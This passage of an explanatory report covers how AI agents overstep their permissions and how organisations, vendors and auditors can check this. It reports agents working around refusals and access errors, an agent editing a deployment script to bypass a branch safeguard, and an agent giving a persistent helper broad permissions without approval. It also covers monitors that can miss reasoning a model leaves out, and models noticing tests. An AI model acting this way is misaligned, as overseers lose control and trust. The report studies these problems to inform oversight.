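| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

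For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy prevented about four fifths of the unauthorised transactions, so most of them seem to have happened because nobody had stated the limit. In the remaining 7.4%, the model had the policy and either misread it or ignored it. The policy helped much less with GPT-6 Astra, which behaved better without it, and did not reduce data leaks. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks confusing, so the rates are much higher than users should expect in ordinary work.

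Agents may also need to be told explicitly not to work around a refusal. In one test, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a denial from Auto-review, which tells the agent not to attempt anything similar. In another, where the obstacle was a warning from the software it was using, such as an access error, it looked for another way to finish the task in 19% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64%. The situations mostly had little at stake, and they differed between the two tests, so the wording of the refusal is only one possible explanation for the results.

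### Changing its own permissions

When an agent changes its own settings, it affects every later action under those settings, whereas other oversteps usually affect only one task. The six cybersecurity agencies therefore want to ban agents from changing their own privileges, and Anthropic's reviewer blocks such changes by default.

OpenAI found examples of this when it simulated GPT-6 Astra's use inside the company. It took 54,218 past Codex tasks, had the model produce a new final turn for each, and used another model to simulate the tools' responses. A monitor then looked for behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to.

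In one case, the user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to permit an exception and tried to deploy. The user had clearly asked for the deployment, but may not have had the authority to overrule whoever wrote the safeguard. Unless someone reversed the edit, the exception would remain in the script for the next deployment.

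In another case, a user asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the changes when they met certain conditions. Astra gave the helper every action in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it to run. In doing so, the agent reclassified actions for a second agent that would keep running after the user had moved on. Some loosening was predictable, since an hourly helper wouldn't be much use if it waited for a person each time, but merging code doesn't require every permission in a chat system.

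The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns at this severity level or above (0.063%), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, a company that ran 10,000 such tasks a week could expect about six flags. Not all of them would involve permissions, since the category also includes deleting data and uploading sensitive files. Across all severity levels, the monitor flagged credential searches more often with Astra than with its predecessor.

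The fall from 73 to 34 may overstate the improvement. The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. Some oversteps could therefore have become harder to see without becoming rarer. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the fall was slightly larger when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness. The tests with refusals and warnings are better evidence that Astra's behaviour improved, because they measure what the model did next.

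### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A vendor can also respond to overstepping by withholding the model. OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). The model also fell short in how it reported its work to users. Ray (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back.

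Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that Jain described the choice as a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task runs into difficulty. Choosing the penalty in training poses the same difficulty, because too small a penalty encourages workarounds and too large a penalty encourages giving up.

None of these accounts gives a rate of unauthorised actions, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the standard or how strict that standard was. OpenAI had also disclosed that some of its agents had accessed American and Australian government websites in ways the company didn't intend, but IANS notes that the reports don't connect those incidents to this model.

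The decision still protected users in a way their own settings couldn't. If OpenAI had released the model, the allow rules people had saved while using its predecessors would have applied to it from the start. Users in bypass mode would have had almost no other protection.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz doubts this is reassuring, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, and because the tasks become more demanding. In a later post, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz calls mission creep "common" with the new model. This is one commentator's impression, not a measured rate, but it concerns ordinary use, which vendors' tests can only approximate.

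### How one overstep becomes a looser rule

Deleting the shared branches didn't change any rule about deleting branches. An overstep loosens the classification only if a person accepts it or a setting lets the agent make the change. A user might save an allow rule after several similar requests, or accept a description of trusted systems that the agent drafted. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra could turn off the helper's approvals because it had access to the setting. Whoever gave it that access had already allowed it to reclassify actions, perhaps without realising it.

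The publicised incidents mostly led to stricter controls. Anthropic designed auto mode to block the kinds of action in its log, and Replit made live databases harder for its agent to reach. But incidents usually become public because someone objects. A user who is pleased that the agent found a way past an error has no reason to report it, and may give the agent more freedom next time. These unreported successes are probably more likely to cause drift than a publicised failure such as a deleted database.

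OpenAI now also monitors GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions while customers use it. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the product may ask the user to review the action before continuing. In products built on OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks. If most pauses are false alarms, users may start approving the paused actions by reflex, and an overstep that the monitor caught would then go ahead with the user's approval.

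## How changes to a classification can be checked, and by whom

Operators of oil refineries and chemical plants have learned over decades how warnings lose their value. They now have routines for deciding which alarms should exist and who may change them, and an organisation could use most of these routines for its agents.

### Alarm rationalisation

In alarm rationalisation, a team of operators and engineers goes through a plant's alarms one at a time and decides which to keep. For every alarm they keep, they write down what could cause it, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do, and how long the operator has to do it. If an alarm requires no action from the operator, they delete it or turn it into a log entry. If the operator couldn't respond in time, the plant needs an interlock instead.

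A permission prompt can go through the same questions. The tank in this example is invented.

| | High level in a tank | Agent wants to delete a folder on the shared drive |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The inlet valve has stuck open | The agent has misread a request to tidy up |
| Consequence if nobody responds | The tank overflows | Last year's client reports disappear |
| Response | Close the valve by hand | Compare the list of files with the request, then refuse or move the folder |
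| Time to respond | 15 minutes | As long as the user likes, because the agent waits |

The team's answers go into a master list. Software can compare the plant's live settings with the list and report any difference, and anyone who wants to move an alarm limit must first get approval to change the list. Operators can still silence, or "shelve", a nuisance alarm for a set time, after which it comes back automatically. The next shift can see which alarms the last one shelved.

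If a plant has 3,000 alarms and a team of four spends ten minutes on each, the review takes 2,000 hours of staff time. A plant can't repeat the review often, so it matters whether the gains last.

There is little evidence on whether the gains from clean-ups last. Published accounts tend to compare the number of alarms before a clean-up with the number soon afterwards, and the hospital studies have the same weakness. Johns Hopkins Bayview, for instance, followed its doctors for only five months after removing the intermediate drug alerts. ISA-18.2, the American alarm standard, requires permanent monitoring, control of changes and audits, which implies that the gains won't last unaided. Simple arithmetic supports this. If the plant cut its 3,000 alarms to 1,000 and then added five a week as it installed new pumps and sensors, no single week's additions would look careless, but it would be back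 at 3,000 in less than eight years.

### Management of change

In 1974, staff at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor and connected the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe. They sketched the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody calculated whether it could take the sideways forces on it. The pipe failed two months later, and the explosion killed 28 people.

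Management of change is the duty to review a modification before making it. Under the 1992 American rule on process safety, a company must first set out the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last, and who has to authorise it. The company must state the duration because temporary arrangements, like the pipe at Flixborough, tend to stay in place.

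The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new pump that meets the same specification as the old one. The exemption is sensible, but it tempts people to call other changes replacements in kind to avoid the review. Boeing's redesign of MCAS on the 737 MAX was not a replacement in kind, but it kept the old name and most of the old paperwork.

When an agent product gets a new model, the classification can seem unchanged because the saved rules carry over. An operator could treat each new model as a change by suspending the broadest allow rules, testing the model, and then restoring the rules that still make sense. Anthropic gives enterprise customers a similar chance to review a change to its defaults. It has promised to email their administrators before auto mode becomes the default, and they can pin the old default while they decide.

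### Reasons, owners and expiry dates

Some agent products already have a place to record why a rule exists. OpenAI (2026) publishes examples from its own Codex rules, each with a written justification. One rule lets the agent run `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs` outside the sandbox without approval. These commands show the state of a cluster of servers. The rule's justification is "Allows Kubernetes resource inspection for debugging."

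A later reviewer can learn from the entry what the rule is for, but not what would make it unsafe. The pattern also covers `kubectl get secret`, which can print stored passwords in an easily decoded form if the employee's account has access to them. A more useful entry would add that the account can't read secrets, which a reviewer could verify in a minute. It would also name an owner, so that someone is responsible for the rule and it lapses if they leave.

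Exceptions should expire too. OpenAI lets its staff approve a type of action for one session only, which is the simplest form of expiry. For longer exceptions, a rough calculation can suggest a limit. Let a be the time it takes to renew a rule, λ the chance per year that circumstances make it wrong, and h the loss per year while it is wrong. If the rule lasts T years, renewals cost a/T per year. A rule that goes wrong stays wrong for half the period on average, which costs λ × h × T/2 per year. The total is lowest when:

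T = √(2a / (λ × h))

Suppose a renewal takes one minute, there is a 10% chance per year that a colleague starts using the folder, and the agent deletes the folder once a month. In the scratch directory, where a mistake wastes ten minutes, the best limit is about five months. On the shared drive, where a mistake wastes 40 hours, it is about ten days, which amounts to asking every time because the agent deletes the folder only once a month. The calculation assumes that whoever renews the rule looks at it first, since renewing by reflex takes a minute and has no benefit.

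Changes to the rules need a stricter check than the actions they govern, because a wrong rule can repeat, each time it applies, the damage that a wrong approval does once. Microsoft eventually accepted this argument when it made Windows prompt users before any change to the User Account Control level. For a shared drive, an operator might let one user approve a single deletion but require a second person to approve a standing rule. If the second person takes two days to answer, users will be tempted to use bypass mode. It therefore makes sense to let anyone tighten a rule immediately and require the second approval only for loosening it.

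OpenAI's setup would also allow a trial of a looser rule, because administrators can test different configurations on different teams. One team could work under the looser rule for a month while a similar team kept the old one.

### An audit over two quarters

Controls on changes don't show whether people still pay attention, so an organisation also has to measure what happens in practice. The example below and all the numbers in its table are invented. A company with 50 agent users tracks four measures, and each quarter its auditors plant 200 dangerous requests among the real permission prompts. The table counts the planted requests separately from the real ones.

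| Invented figures | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agent actions that a person checked | 6.0% (24,000 of 400,000) | 6.0% (30,000 of 500,000) |
| Share of allow rules broad enough to run any program | 12% | 9% |
| Share of prompts that users refused | 3.0% (720) | 3.1% (930) |
| Planted dangerous requests that users refused | 62% (124 of 200) | 41% (82 of 200) |

Users are catching far fewer of the dangerous requests than before. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 11 to 31 percentage points. A manager who saw only the first three rows would miss this and be pleased, because people are checking as large a share of actions as before, the rules are narrower, and users refuse slightly more.

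The refusal rate doesn't show that users are catching a smaller share of dangerous requests, because most of the requests they refuse are harmless. Suppose 1% of the real requests are dangerous, about the share that OpenAI's reviewer model denied at the Codex sandbox boundary, and users catch them as often as they catch the planted ones. In the first quarter, users would refuse 149 dangerous requests and approve 91. In the second, they would refuse 123 and approve 177. Refusals of harmless requests would rise from 571 to 807, perhaps because the agent was proposing more work that nobody wanted. The refusal rate would therefore rise even though approvals of dangerous requests nearly doubled.

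The planted requests can also help find the cause. Suppose half of them were deletions and half were attempts to send data out of the company. Users caught 64 of the 100 deletions in the first quarter and 61 in the second, but the number of data leaks they caught fell from 60 to 21. The company had switched to a new model between the two quarters, and the auditors had written each quarter's requests in the style of the current model. The old model proposed an upload as a command with a visible destination, but the new one put the upload inside a script, so users saw only `python sync.py`. Telling users to concentrate would not help, because the prompt needs to show which files will leave and where they will go.

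Airports test their X-ray screeners in much the same way, by inserting images of weapons into scans of real luggage. The method has some limits when applied to agents:

- Auditors must make sure that the planted command never runs, as Anthropic did in its experiment.
- Planting 200 requests among 24,000 nearly doubles how often users meet a dangerous one, which may keep them more alert than they would otherwise be. Auditors also tend to plant obvious dangers. Both suggest that users catch fewer real ones.
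- Small organisations can't measure much. If users catch 12 of 20 planted requests, the true rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

Ordinary logs can't replace this test. OpenAI's logs for Codex record users' instructions, approval decisions, the results of tool calls, and which network requests the software allowed or denied. The company uses them to see how often the sandbox blocks or interrupts people and where the setup needs tuning. These logs and the settings files together would be enough for the first three rows of the table. An AI agent also uses the logs to investigate security alerts and passes its analysis to the security team, but a dangerous command that a user approved may never cause an alert. An organisation that tunes its rules using interruptions alone will probably loosen them, because interruptions are the only drawback it can see.

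Planted requests matter even more once a reviewer model takes over classification. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and says its process no longer depends on hand-written lists of permitted commands. With fewer such lists, the second row of the table is much less useful. Most of the classification now depends on Anthropic's instructions to the reviewer and how the reviewer interprets them. A customer can still test how well this works by sending the reviewer requests it should block, and repeating the test whenever Anthropic changes the model.

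### What vendors can and can't check themselves

Vendors are in the best position to run these tests. They see far more prompts than any one customer does, so their samples are large enough, and they can test a new version before anyone relies on it.

But vendors also benefit from fewer interruptions. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it makes models such as Claude Opus 5 more practical to leave running for hours, and customers who pay by usage will spend more when they do that. The company choosing what to test, what to compare it with and when to publish therefore has a commercial interest in the answer, though this doesn't make its results wrong. Outsiders can help even when the vendor is trying hard. Apollo Research's attacks, for example, helped Anthropic lower auto mode's miss rate.

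An outside reviewer may also see evidence that the public can't. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend (misalignment). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards. The reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

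That last finding is a good argument for outside review, because anyone relying on the published version would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring. But METR's review, which it called "relatively lightweight", was based entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither.

### How independent an outside reviewer can be

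Anthropic has since given METR more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access like an employee's, and said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

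The first results of this access show that a reviewer who has seen a company's private data can publicly dispute its classification, but that the public can't easily judge who is right. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to state that they depended on redacted material, but it also says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

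In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too vague to verify, so investigators should concentrate on producing evidence. Outside scientists also have different incentives from company staff, since a catastrophe would harm them but they gain much less from going faster. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a thorough evaluator from a friendly one, so companies can more easily choose the friendly one.

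That reasoning applies to permission prompts too. Readers can't easily assess the claim that auto mode catches more dangerous commands than people do without seeing the commands. A vendor could publish a sample of them after retiring the test set, so that attackers would learn little about the current test set.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff and only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it.

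Anthropic's October terms address part of this criticism, which Gyges had published a month earlier. A company that can't veto a report has less control over the reviewer, and Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. The criticism about authority still applies, because a company that voluntarily invites a reviewer can usually stop doing so, and only a law can make a reluctant company take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise depended on those companies' participation.

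### The Illinois audit law

Illinois now has a law that requires independent audits of frontier AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. California and New York have similar laws but don't require independent audits.

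The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some developers to hire an auditor with relevant expertise each year. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. These details come from the engrossed bill, a version from before the governor signed it.

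These terms are stricter than METR's arrangement in that the developer can't choose to go without an audit. But the audit will cover very little of what determines whether an agent asks before deleting a folder. It will check whether the developer has complied with the law, which mainly requires it to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These kinds include an AI model helping to make a biological weapon, committing a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

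| Question | Would the audit cover it? |
|---|---|
| Does the developer follow its own published plan? | Yes |
| Does it manage the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight and cause a catastrophe? | Yes |
| Are the plan's thresholds in the right place? | Apparently not directly, since the auditor judges compliance |
| Do users notice dangerous commands in permission prompts? | No, unless the developer's plan relies on them to prevent a catastrophe |
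| Has a customer saved an allow rule that is too broad? | No |

Unlike a chemical plant, the law also lets a developer make a material change to its plan before explaining it. The developer then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Qualified auditors may also be scarce at first. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the field has about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

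### What outsiders don't know

People who object to outside review say that outsiders lack local knowledge, as Wool did when auditing companies' firewalls. Anthropic hopes to close this gap by giving outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they understand its systems as well as the company does. That could work for a vendor, which has one set of defaults and one reviewer model to explain and can afford to host six people for months, but it won't work for every operator with a shared drive.

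Some tests require very little local knowledge. Without knowing a company's folders, anyone can see that a user should refuse a command that wipes the home directory, or that a reviewer model should block an upload of passwords to a public website. Outsiders can plant such requests at many companies and compare the results, which no operator could do alone. These tests would measure whether the check works when the danger is obvious.

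People inside the organisation should judge whether the rules themselves are still right. For the shared drive, the administrator who knows where the client reports are is the natural owner of the rule on deletions. Someone else should check that rule, preferably a person whose own work doesn't go faster without the prompts. That person could ask the administrator for a few requests that only a colleague would recognise as dangerous, such as deleting a folder with a dull name that holds last year's reports, and plant them alongside the outsiders' more obvious ones.
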